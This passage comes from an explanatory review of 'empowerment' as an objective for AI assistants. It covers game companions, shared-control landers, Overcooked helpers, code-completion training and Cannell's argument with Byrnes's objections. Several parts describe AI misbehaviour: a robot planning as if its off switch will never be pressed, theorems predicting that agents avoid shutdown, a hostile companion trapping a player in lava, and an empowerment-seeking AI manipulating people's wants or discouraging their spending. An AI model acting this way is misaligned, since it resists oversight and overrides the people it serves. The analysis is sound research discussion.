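In the press release, Salge says that in a dangerous situation the robot would try to keep the person alive and uninjured, but he adds that "we don't want to be oppressively protected by robots". Human empowerment is meant to cover both concerns, because people lose options when they are injured and also when they are confined, as in the Asimov story about safe containers. In his 2017 essay for The Conversation, *Asimov's laws won't stop robots harming humans*, Salge writes that a robot would normally avoid pushing people but would push someone out of the way of a falling object.

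Suppose a person who is free to move around can reach 64 outcomes, which is 6 bits of empowerment, but has a probability p of being killed, which would leave them with zero. Their average empowerment is 6(1 − p). If a robot locks them in a safe cell with four possible outcomes, they have 2 bits. To maximize average empowerment, the robot should leave them free unless their risk of death is above two thirds, which is more risk than most people would want it to ignore. But a safe and comfortable house with 32 outcomes gives them 5 bits, so the robot should lock them in there once the risk passes one sixth. The objective is therefore a strong safeguard against harsh confinement but a weak one when the confinement is pleasant.

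Salge and Polani also note that a robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet but would miss the benefit of environmental laws, which restrict people now to prevent damage later. A longer horizon would fix this, but the robot would then also consider more distant dangers, which would give it more reasons to restrict people.

### A companion in a dungeon

The 2017 paper takes several of its examples from a video game. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) had built a companion for it in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*. (NPCs, or non-player characters, are the characters that the game controls.) The player crosses rooms and corridors while enemies attack, and every character can move, shoot or wait. The companion picks the action with the highest expected value of

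0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × companion-to-player transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment,

looking two turns ahead. The researchers call this *coupled empowerment maximization*. They found the weights by trial and error and kept them the same in four scenarios.

When an enemy was about to kill the player, the companion shot the enemy, as long as the player's empowerment had any weight in its score. At first, it ignored injuries that wouldn't kill the player within two turns, because characters in the game act just as well with one health point as with ten. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the companion sometimes even shot the player, since this didn't change the score. The researchers fixed this by making a character's actions fail more often as its health falls. If half of them fail, a player choosing between stepping forward and staying put has 0.32 bits of empowerment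 instead of 1, like the person whose lamp switch works half the time.

In the second scenario, the player walked through a narrow corridor into another room. The companion's own empowerment is low in a corridor, where it can only go forwards or backwards. It would have stayed behind if guided by that alone, but transfer empowerment made it follow.

The third scenario tested whether the companion would get in the way. It stayed close to the player but stood diagonally from them, leaving their path clear. It also tended to flee from the player's line of fire, because it assumed that the player chose actions at random. Salge said this meant it treated the player as "kind of a psychopath". The researchers added a "trust" assumption, under which the companion ignores any player action that would probably kill it. Pressing an off switch is such an action, so a robot built this way would plan as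 if nobody would press it.

Finally, enemies threatened both characters at once. If the player could survive a hit, the companion first saved itself, then killed the player's attacker, and then dealt with its own. If the next hit would kill the player, the companion sacrificed itself to save them. The different outcomes came from the weighted sum, not from a rule about who comes first.

### Who influences whom

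The companion maximized its own influence on the player, whereas the 2017 proposal maximizes the person's influence on the robot. Both objectives keep the agent close enough to help, but the companion's objective rewards any ability to change what the player perceives, including by blocking or shooting them.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) showed that rewarding a companion for influencing the player does little to ensure that it helps them. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, they kept this reward but gave the player's own empowerment a weight of −0.5, which turned the companion into an enemy. It pushed the player into lava and blocked the way out. When the researchers also let it heal the player, it kept the player alive in the lava with too little health to escape, which preserved its own control while leaving the player almost none. In the 2016 companion, therefore, only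 the positive weight on the player's empowerment made the influence benign.

Salge and Polani give two reasons for having the robot maximize the person's influence over it, rather than its own influence over the person. First, the robot should have no incentive to take control away from the person. Second, influence can depend on how the other party reacts. A robot that maximizes the person's influence can improve the score by reacting more reliably to them, whereas a robot that maximizes its own influence scores higher if the person reacts more reliably to it. Salge and Polani thought that a robot couldn't optimize people's reactions and that people shouldn't have to do it themselves. An assistant that talks with someone every day might be able to change how they react, which strengthens the case for the direction Salge and Polani chose in 2017.

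### Weights and other open problems

Salge and Polani think a strict ranking like that of Asimov's laws would fail here, because a robot can almost always find some tiny gain in human empowerment and so would never consider the other two quantities. They imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth be destroyed. Asimov's laws forbid the scratch, even though losing all the robots would leave many people without help. A weighted sum avoids this result, but they know of no natural way to choose the weights. They expect only that one bit of human empowerment should count for more than one bit of human-to-robot transfer empowerment.

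Salge and Polani suggest that a long enough horizon might make the weights unnecessary. With such a horizon, the robot would keep itself working and respond to people because both would increase human empowerment later. This is a conjecture, and they only ran simulations with horizons of a few steps. They also calculated empowerment without feedback, which can't properly account for the robot's reactions along the way, although the proposal relies on those reactions for obedience.

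A robot that is still building its model of the world can't distinguish a person it doesn't yet understand from one who acts at random, so it may avoid people before it has learned how they behave. Salge and Polani suggest that such robots would need something like the socialization of young animals.

Salge told Quanta Magazine that the team hadn't put the human version on a real robot because the computation was too slow. The evidence for the companion was informal, since the researchers designed the scenarios and judged the behaviour by watching it. A master's thesis at Aalto University, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, later reported results from 39,240 test games on 120 maps, with a search algorithm as the player. The character designed to be hostile lowered the player's score compared with one that acted at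 random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge. This may be because losing options usually hurts a player, while extra options help only if the player has a use for them.

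## What assistants trained to empower people did in experiments

Since 2020, researchers have gone beyond the dungeon companion by training assistants, through trial and error or on written examples, and comparing them with rivals. The empowering assistants usually outperform the rivals. But in most of the experiments, another program takes the person's place. Most of the assistants also maximize a substitute for channel-capacity empowerment, and the results depend heavily on that substitute.

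Du and colleagues gave their assistant a reward with two parts:

R = R_original + c × E_human.

R_original covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c is the weight on that estimate.

### Freeing a person from a ring of blocks

The first test uses a small grid and a simulated person who always steps towards a goal square when they can. Some blocks are too heavy for the person to move, but the assistant can move any block to an adjacent free square. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one set-up, two blocks shut the person into a corner. In the other, the person starts in the centre with a block on each of the four sides.

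For comparison, Du and colleagues built assistants that infer a person's goal from their actions. The team ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infers goal from two candidates, right one included | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
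| Infers goal from two candidates, right one missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers goal from every square on the grid | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

With a short and correct list of goals, goal inference works better than empowerment: it always succeeds, and from the centre it takes about half as many steps. With a wrong or very long list, about half of its trials from the centre fail. The average step counts don't reflect this because they exclude failed trials. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, the average for the assistant that considers every square would be about 501 instead of 2.27.

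The failures happened when the assistant moved a block onto the goal. The person walked up to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and the trial ran out of time. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would move the block away, because the block limits where the person can go. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods, for instance by switching to empowerment when the person is stuck.

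A real person would point at the block or complain, and a better inference method would treat the waiting as a clue. The 50% figure is a fair warning about this version of goal inference, but it is weak evidence of how often a good version would fail.

### Sharing the controls of a lander

Lunar Lander is a simple video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Most people find it very hard. Du and colleagues added a copilot that sees the lander's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags. The copilot replaces the player's input with another action only when it estimates that the other action would be better by more than a set margin.

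The experiment compared two versions of the assistant. Both received a reward for landing at the right site, and one also received a small bonus for empowerment. The experiment therefore measured what empowerment adds to a task reward, not how an assistant trained only on empowerment would perform.

To calculate the bonus, the program simulated ten random flights from the lander's current position and measured the variance of the end positions. This is fast, but variance can rank landers differently than bits do. Suppose one lander can land only at 0 or 10 metres, and another at any whole number of metres from 0 to 10. The first offers 1 bit of control and the second 3.5 bits. But if each lander's possible positions are equally likely, the variance is 25 for the first and only 10 for the second. Variance also rises when gusts of wind scatter the lander, just as the flickering lamp had high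 entropy without anyone controlling it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute works only if random disturbances are small and similar everywhere. Because the player and the copilot fly the same craft, the bonus also measures how steerable the lander is regardless of which of them is steering.

They first tried the copilots with simulated pilots, each with a different handicap.

| Simulated pilot | Lands alone | With ordinary copilot | With empowerment bonus |
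| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers left and right but never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that made random mistakes. That pilot did worse with an ordinary copilot than alone. But the pilot in the first row does nothing, so it can't have gained any control, and its extra landings came from a copilot that flew better by itself. A higher landing rate can therefore mean that the pilot has more control, that the copilot is doing more of the flying, or both.

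Twenty people then practised for 25 games and played 50 with each copilot. The order varied, and nobody told them how the two differed. They landed in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and in 33% with the empowering one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

Participants' answers about control were less clear. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated "I had sufficient control over the lander's movement" at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it. They rated the statement that the copilot often overrode useful controls at 4.5 with the bonus and 5.35 without it. Both differences favour the empowering copilot, but neither is statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. The only significant difference was in how strongly they agreed that the copilot made parts of the task easier. According to their comments, the empowering copilot kept the lander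 steadier but left them less control of the side thrusters. They therefore reached their goal more often partly by giving up some direct control.

The results depend heavily on the weight c. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 and settled on 0.001. With a larger weight, the copilot concentrates on stability, and if the weight is too large, it overrides the player and hovers, which prevents landing. This is expected, because a hovering lander can reach more places than a landed one, so landing lowers the empowerment score even though it is the goal of the game. In the successful version, the task reward outweighed this loss.

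### Counting another agent's choices

Du and colleagues' assistant needs a simulator to try out random actions from any state. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted a helper that could learn just by observing. Their helper maximizes the choice of another agent, the leader, and they tried three definitions of choice. *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps. *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given how the leader behaves. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

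Entropic choice is calculated like effective empowerment, but without subtracting the uncertainty about the result that remains once the leader's actions are known. The two are equal if every action has a certain result, but when results are partly random, entropic choice counts the randomness as part of the leader's choice.

In one grid world, the leader must pass through a door to reach an apple, and the door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. A helper that looked far enough ahead went to the switch and stayed there. In a second world, the door is always open and the apple lies in a dead end, so the leader can fetch it without help. A helper that didn't look far ahead stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because a dead end offers few places to go. A helper that looked further ahead stayed out of the way, presumably because it accounted for the leader being able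 to come back out.

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' method in the same two worlds with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The helper opened the door only with a horizon of 3, but it blocked the dead end with horizons of 3 and 12, so no horizon passed both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the estimate mixed in the helper's own empowerment. Their own method passed both tests with a long horizon and enough weight on the future, but someone has to choose these settings, and with the wrong ones the helper gets in the way.

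Looking many steps ahead takes too much computation in larger worlds, so Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice there. In a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. The helper received no reward for apples, but the leader still collected about as many as with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers trained on the leader's reward. The researchers' explanation is that the leader's reward changes only when a pursuer catches it, whereas its immediate choice changes at every step, so the helpers had more to learn from.

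Immediate choice is high when the leader is nearly indifferent between its actions and low when one action is clearly best. A leader with a pursuer close behind has only one good way to run, so protecting it raises the score. But the score is also low when the leader is one step from its goal, because one action is again clearly best. The leaders were programs with fixed habits, so the helpers could not raise the score by making them hesitate, but an assistant might be able to do that to a person.

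### Learning from what follows each action

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proposes a method called *empowerment via successor representations* (ESR). ESR estimates effective empowerment, including the subtraction, and doesn't need a simulator. Training runs in a loop.

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program picks a moment from the records and a state that followed some random number of steps later. It mixes this state with later states from other records. A neural network sees the situation and both agents' actions, and learns to pick out the state that really followed.
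3. A second network learns the same task without seeing the person's action.
4. The assistant's reward is the first network's score for the real later state minus the second network's score.
5. The assistant adjusts its behaviour to collect more of this reward, and the loop starts again.

If the networks have learned their task perfectly, the reward is

log [P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g | s, a_R)]

plus a constant that doesn't affect what the assistant should do. Here s is the current state, g is the later state, and a_R and a_H are the actions of the robot and the human. The ratio measures how much better one can predict the future by knowing what the person just did.

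The two buttons from the earlier example open and shut a door, and each fails 10% of the time. Someone who doesn't know which button the person pressed gives the door a 50% chance of opening, while someone who knows they pressed "open" gives it 90%. The reward is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits if the door opens and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits if the button fails. The average is 0.53 bits, the same as the exact calculation. If the assistant blocks the door, both predictions are the same and the reward is zero.

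Because the rewards add up over time, the assistant can accept a low score now to put the person in a better position later. In a grid world, a version of the assistant that took the most empowering action at each step did far worse than one that planned ahead.

The first experiments used Du and colleagues' block-moving task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, ESR and the older method eventually performed about equally well, though ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

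The second set of experiments used *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkwardly shaped kitchen. The partner was a program that imitates recorded human play. The table gives the average game score with each kind of assistant.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
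| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR has the highest score in every kitchen, but the other two methods were weak baselines. An assistant that acts at random (last column) beats Du and colleagues' method everywhere and beats reward inference in two of the three kitchens, by 30 points in the Cramped Room. ESR's lead over the random assistant is more informative, at 21%, 40% and 32% in the three kitchens. These are solid gains, but they do not show that empowerment beats good goal inference, such as Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft helper, which came a year later and was not part of the comparison.

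One episode illustrates what the objective rewards. The assistant waited until its partner put an onion into an empty pot, then added another onion to the same pot. This increased the effect of the partner's action, but finishing a second pot that was nearly full would probably have produced a soup sooner. Some cooks would like this kind of help, but others would prefer the faster soup.

No real people took part, and it isn't obvious how the method would work with them. The assistant learns from its mistakes while it plays, so a person would have to put up with an incompetent helper at first. It also has to see the person's actions, which is easy in a game but hard in a real kitchen. The experiments include only one simulated person to help, whereas Yang and colleagues later tested empowering assistants with a bystander present. The paper also proves a link between its objective and the reward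 people achieve, under strong assumptions about how their goals vary.

### Completing code up to the next decision

A method that learns only from existing text avoids the trial and error. Ellis, Myers and colleagues, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language models to suggest code as a programmer types. Their method, Empower, is very simple. It takes a finished program, cuts it off at a random point, and asks a language model how predictable the following text is. The assistant then trains on the longest continuation that is predictable enough. In symbols, this is the largest i for which

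−log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η,

where tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and η is a threshold that the designers choose.

Suppose a programmer has typed `for i in ra`, and the finished program continues as follows. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Next piece | Its probability | Probability of the whole continuation | In bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
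| `nge(` | 99% | 99% | 0.01 |
| `n` | 90% | 89% | 0.17 |
| `):` | 97% | 86% | 0.21 |
| `if` | 35% | 30% | 1.73 |
| `grid[i]` | 15% | 4.5% | 4.46 |

With η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above 80%. The training example therefore ends at the colon, and the assistant learns to leave the body of the loop to the programmer. With η = 4, the threshold is 6.25%, so the example also includes the word `if`.

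The rule is linked to empowerment because the information that the next piece of text gives about the final program can't exceed that piece's entropy. If the text is easy to predict, writing it gives the programmer almost no influence over the result, so the assistant might as well write it. But text that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give the programmer much influence. Whether a programmer calls a variable `total` or `count` may be quite unpredictable, though the program runs the same either way. The rule still leaves that choice to the programmer, as it does with decisions that matter.

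The training text came from Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, rather than from people. It consisted of one solution to each of 4,138 programming problems, and Ellis and colleagues kept the wrong solutions too. The model that judged predictability received the code but not the problem, so "predictable" means predictable to a reader who doesn't know what the program is for.

The first experiment tested the assistants on 554 competition problems, with a larger language model as the programmer. In each round, the assistant suggested some code, the programmer accepted or rejected it, and then the programmer wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows the share of problems solved. It includes two comparisons, the same assistant trained instead to continue the text for 20 tokens, however predictable they are, and the assistant without extra training.

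| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Trained on next 20 tokens | No extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |

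Empower came first in all six pairings. It also led on a score that gives less credit for a correct solution the more the programmer had to read and write. A correct solution counts as 0.999 to the power of (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written), so one that took 200 tokens of reading and 200 of writing counts as 0.89.

Ellis and colleagues report an average gain of 192% over a trained baseline. That is close to the largest of the table's six gains over the 20-token version, which is 191% (from 9.7% to 28.2%). The smallest is 31%, and the average is about 107%. The abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning drops the 192% figure and relies on the study with people.

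The table lacks a row for the programmer working alone, and that comparison would help a great deal here. The simulated programmers are much larger models than the assistants, so a talkative assistant may mostly introduce bugs, and a quiet one may do well just by interfering less. By contrast, if an assistant programs better than the person it helps, stopping at every decision keeps the person in control but may lead to a worse program.

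### Eighteen programmers and what they preferred

In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems, one of which was to simulate a player walking around a grid with lava squares. They spent 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was Llama 3.1 8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model with no extra training and a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher could see which assistant was which.

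| Measure | Empower | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

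The 78% is 14 out of 18 people. The reported p-value of 0.015 comes from a one-sided test, and a 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 94%. The preference is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, but people rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from both assistants. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, each person accepted about 17 from it and about 21 from the other assistant. Acceptance was also a poor guide to usefulness in the simulations. When Llama 3.3 70B was the programmer, it accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant with a limit of ten tokens and solved 15.6% of the problems. With the Empower version, it accepted 32% of suggestions and solved 28.2% of the problems.

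The results for people cover what they preferred, accepted and deleted, but don't show whether anyone got further with their program. Preference alone is weak evidence of empowerment, because people may like an assistant either for leaving them in charge or for doing things for them. *Who's in Charge?* found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them.

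Another, simpler explanation for the 78% is that Empower's suggestions were about half as long as the other assistant's and came less often. An untrained assistant that made equally short and rare suggestions might have done as well, but the study didn't include one. The simulations did include a ten-token limit, and there Empower solved more problems in every pairing, although the smallest lead (21.8% against 19.8%) is within the margin of error.

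### More options or less typing?

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* explains the result by saying people like an assistant that completes the "easy tasks" and leaves them the interesting work. That sounds right, but it also describes a good autocomplete. A designer who had never heard of empowerment might build an assistant that way to avoid annoying people with wrong guesses.

One can still argue that saving keystrokes gives people more options, because time is limited. Suppose one keystroke in five is a free choice between two possibilities and the other four are routine. With 50 keystrokes, a programmer makes 10 choices and can produce 2^10 different programs, which is 10 bits of empowerment. If an assistant fills in only the routine parts, all 50 keystrokes are choices, which gives 50 bits.

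But Empower doesn't calculate any of this. It measures how predictable the next piece of text is and never compares the programs that a person could go on to write. A library that makes a new kind of program feasible could greatly increase the programmer's options, but if the suggestion is surprising, the rule gives the assistant no reason to make it. Empower is better described as an assistant that avoids taking decisions away from people than as one that maximizes their options.

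Even that depends on η. In the simulations η was 0.32, so the assistants trained on continuations with a probability above 80%. In the study with people it was 4, which lowered the limit to 6.25%. This value was chosen because participants in a pilot tended to prefer it, apparently because they wanted a little more done for them than the strict rule allows. Each step can still be fairly predictable, since a continuation of twelve tokens passes if the tokens have an average probability of about 80%, but every suggestion can also include a few real choices.

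### Agents that work alone

All these assistants work alongside the person they help. Coding agents now work unsupervised for long stretches, and it isn't clear what empowering the user would mean in that setting. Ellis and colleagues propose that an agent could take any action the person would predictably have taken, and otherwise hand control to the person. They tested this only on code suggestions.

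Because Empower's limit applies to the whole continuation, small uncertainties add up. If each of an agent's steps is 99.9% predictable, the agent reaches the limit after about 220 steps with η = 0.32 and about 2,770 with η = 4. It would then have to ask, even if no single step was much of a decision. Running an agent overnight would need a different rule, perhaps one that separates decisions the person cares about from the rest. But that rule would require some of the guessing about people's goals that empowerment was meant to avoid.

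The most capable empowerment-driven agents so far increase their own empowerment rather than a person's. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained one in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. *The Geometry of Empowerment* had pointed out that there was no way to maximize capacity in large worlds, and their method goes a good way towards providing one. The method trains two policies. The first learns many different skills from each starting point. A starting point's estimated empowerment is higher when the results show more clearly which skill the agent used. The second policy steers the agent towards starting points with high estimates.

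With empowerment as its only reward, the agent gathered wood, made tools, fought off zombies and, early in training, built a house. It reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per game, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without outside rewards. The designers chose to measure empowerment only over the agent's inventory, because otherwise it could have earned reward by controlling its own hunger or health, including by making itself ill.

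This supports the old prediction that an agent seeking empowerment will collect resources and try to survive. It also illustrates how much depends on whose empowerment the agent maximizes. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeker. Adapting the method to empower a person would not be simple, because the agent discovered its skills by practising for a billion steps, which would take a person about 32 years at one action per second.

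## Whether more options serve what people want

In the experiments, researchers knew what the player, cook or programmer was trying to do, so they could check whether an empowering assistant had helped. Outside experiments, the case for such an assistant depends on the claim that people do better with more options, whatever they want. The most ambitious defence of this claim is Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay about how to make very capable AI safe.

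### Cannell's argument

Cannell starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals want many of the same things along the way, such as money, knowledge, allies and survival. He estimates that about 100 billion cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms pass between a person's birth and the birth of their children. He thinks no brain could plan over so many steps, so evolution made use of instrumental convergence and favoured people who sought power and options in general. In his view, curiosity, the wish for social status and much of what people find fun come from this.

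His argument about AI has three premises.

1. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more power and more options.
2. An AI that secures power and options for people therefore serves their long-term goals without knowing what those goals are.
3. Only short-term wants, such as a good meal, need a separate model, and that model is much easier to build than one of everything people value.

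Cannell concludes that "Safe AI does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values." He includes "almost" in his title because of the third premise.

He also states the first premise mathematically. Let V(wₜ) be how much a person values the state of the world at time t, and let γ be a discount factor slightly below 1. The person wants to maximize Σ γᵗ V(wₜ). Cannell claims that, for a wide class of values V, the plan that maximizes Σ γᵗ P(wₜ), where P is a single measure of power, approaches the plan that maximizes Σ γᵗ V(wₜ) as γ approaches 1.

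Cannell adds that a helpful AI of this kind should be about as easy to build as a selfish one. An AI that seeks its own power has to predict possible futures, find itself in them and estimate how much power it has there. To make it serve people, designers would have it estimate people's power instead. He infers that nearly every technical objection to the helpful AI also applies to the selfish one. But a crude measure of power could be enough to make a selfish AI dangerous, whereas a helpful AI needs a measure that reflects what people want power for. Cannell also admits that people couldn't easily tell the two apart by watching them, because both would begin by gathering power.

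### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved results close to the first premise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over many possible reward functions R, and V*(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent with that reward function could collect from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent gets whatever it does. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of the reward for a single step. Power in this sense is how well an agent could do, on average, if nobody knew its goal.

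Suppose a person stands at a fork where the left corridor leads to one room and the right corridor to three, and they will stay for good in whichever room they enter. If the value of each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best of k rooms is worth k/(k + 1) on average. For a patient person, who doesn't mind the walk, the left corridor is worth 0.50 and the right one 0.75.

The theorem doesn't depend on drawing the values this way. For any reward function that gives the four rooms different values, shuffling those values among the rooms in every possible way puts the best room on the right in three quarters of the versions. More generally, if the futures down one path include a copy of the futures down another, the larger set is the better choice in at least as many shuffled versions as the smaller one. Being switched off usually leads to only one future, so most goals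 give an agent a reason to avoid it. These results concern agents that plan perfectly, but Turner and Tadepalli extended them in 2022 to many less capable ways of making decisions.

The fork also shows how much worse an assistant does when it doesn't know the goal. Suppose it can unlock only one corridor. If it knows which room the person likes best, they end up with a room worth 0.80 on average. If it knows nothing and unlocks the right-hand corridor, they get 0.75. The difference is small, which is a good argument for empowerment when the assistant has no idea what someone wants. But the whole loss falls on the quarter of people whose favourite room is on the left, who get a room worth 0.60 on average instead of 0.80.

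The theorem supports gaining options early, but Cannell's argument requires whole plans to converge. Once people are in the right corridor, their goals lead them to three different rooms, and entering any room leaves them with a single future. An assistant designed only to keep their options open would have them stay in the corridor.

Cannell also argues that errors in a model of people's values compound as those values drift, so a careful forecast of what people will want in the distant future has to spread its probability over a huge range of goals. Maximizing empowerment, he says, amounts to serving that whole range. But people's future wants are more predictable than a random reward function. People in 200 years will almost certainly prefer not to be in agony, even if nobody knows what music they will like, and an assistant that gives every goal equal weight ignores this.

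### A guarantee about average reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains what it describes as the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward. It uses the same model of human choice as goal inference, with β for how reliably a person picks good actions. For a long enough horizon,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) × √E.

Here E is the person's total effective empowerment over the whole interaction, and e is about 2.72. J is the person's average reward across all the goals they might have, scaled to between 0 and 1. If β is 5 and E is 0.25, the average reward is at least 0.27. Raising E to 1 doubles this minimum to 0.54.

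Raising the floor doesn't necessarily raise the reward, which may already be well above it. The floor is also lower for more capable people. If β is 50 instead of 5, the floor at an E of 0.25 is only 0.03.

The theorem assumes a uniform distribution over the person's possible goals, meaning that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely. Its guarantee applies to the average over these goals, not to any particular person's goal. Suppose there are 100 equally likely goals, and an assistant's action raises the reward for 99 of them by 0.02 but cuts the reward for the last one from 1 to 0. The average rises by about 0.01, but a person with the last goal loses all of their reward. According to the paper, the argument also works for some other distributions, but in general the objective needs a correction towards states that people are more likely to want.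 To make that correction, the assistant would have to know something about people's goals.

The theorem also assumes that every state remains possible given unlimited time. Death and having a child are irreversible, so a human life can't meet this condition, though a game that restarts after each round can. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible choices, where keeping options open is most likely to conflict with getting what one wants.

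The theorem requires a "sufficiently" long horizon but doesn't specify how long. The paper's experiments usually used a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, which puts most of the weight on roughly the next ten steps, and nobody knows whether that is long enough.

Over a very long horizon, effective empowerment also has more to do with how clearly people's behaviour reveals their goals than with how much any one choice can change. The proof relies on the direct effect of any single action fading in the distant future, so an action can predict where the person will end up only because it reveals which goal they are pursuing.

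### Saving and spending

A savings example can test Cannell's claim that plans converge. Suppose someone has $1 million, and their satisfaction each year is the logarithm of what they spend, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. This is a common assumption in economics. Their best plan is to spend a fraction 1 − γ of their remaining wealth every year.

| Discount γ | Best spending in the first year |
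| --- | --- |
| 0.95 | $50,000 |
| 0.99 | $10,000 |
| 0.999 | $1,000 |

An assistant that treats wealth as a stock of options would have the person spend nothing. Cannell is right that this plan and the plan of spending a little every year become more alike as γ approaches 1. But by the person's own standard, spending a little every year is still infinitely better than never spending anything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

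Steven Byrnes (2022) argues in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that people want power as a means to final goals such as friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that wants people to have power in the future will not want them to use up that power to achieve those goals. Byrnes thinks such an AI would also prefer that people didn't want to use it up.

An assistant that plans ahead to maximize someone's channel-capacity empowerment has a reason to change what that person wants. Although this measure depends on what people could do, not on what they want, their wants affect what they do today, which affects what they can do tomorrow. Suppose someone has eight possible futures, or 3 bits of empowerment, and is equally likely to keep them all or to commit to a plan that leaves two. Their expected empowerment next year is 2 bits, but it is 3 bits if the assistant talks them out of the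 plan.

Cannell replied to these objections, partly in notes that Byrnes printed alongside them. He agrees that pure empowerment always favours saving over spending, and proposes that the AI also learn people's short-term wants and how much they discount the future. He also suggests that the AI could instead maximize people's empowerment in a particular year, such as 2048, without regard to how they used it in 2049. Byrnes accepts that a fixed date would solve this particular problem. But the AI would still have a reason to discourage spending before that date. Byrnes argues that if the date keeps moving forward, the AI will always aim for people to have power at a later time that never arrives.

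Cannell also thinks a very capable AI could make people wealthier more effectively by creating wealth for them than by making them hungrier for power. This may well be true, but the AI could do both. People can still spend whatever wealth it creates. His essay describes using "some clever words" to steer people towards greater future empowerment as an easy gain.

A better reply is that much spending only exchanges one kind of power for another. One commenter on the essay gave the example of tourists on a submarine trip, who have very few options while they are under water. Cannell answers that the trip gives them knowledge and a good story to share with friends. He similarly argues that a longer horizon would lead the copilot that kept its lander hovering to favour landing, if the fuel could run out and the pilot had years to live afterwards. This argument would work for the lander because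 hovering eventually ends in a crash, but it works less well when people can keep postponing a choice without disaster.

### Children, promises and the end of life

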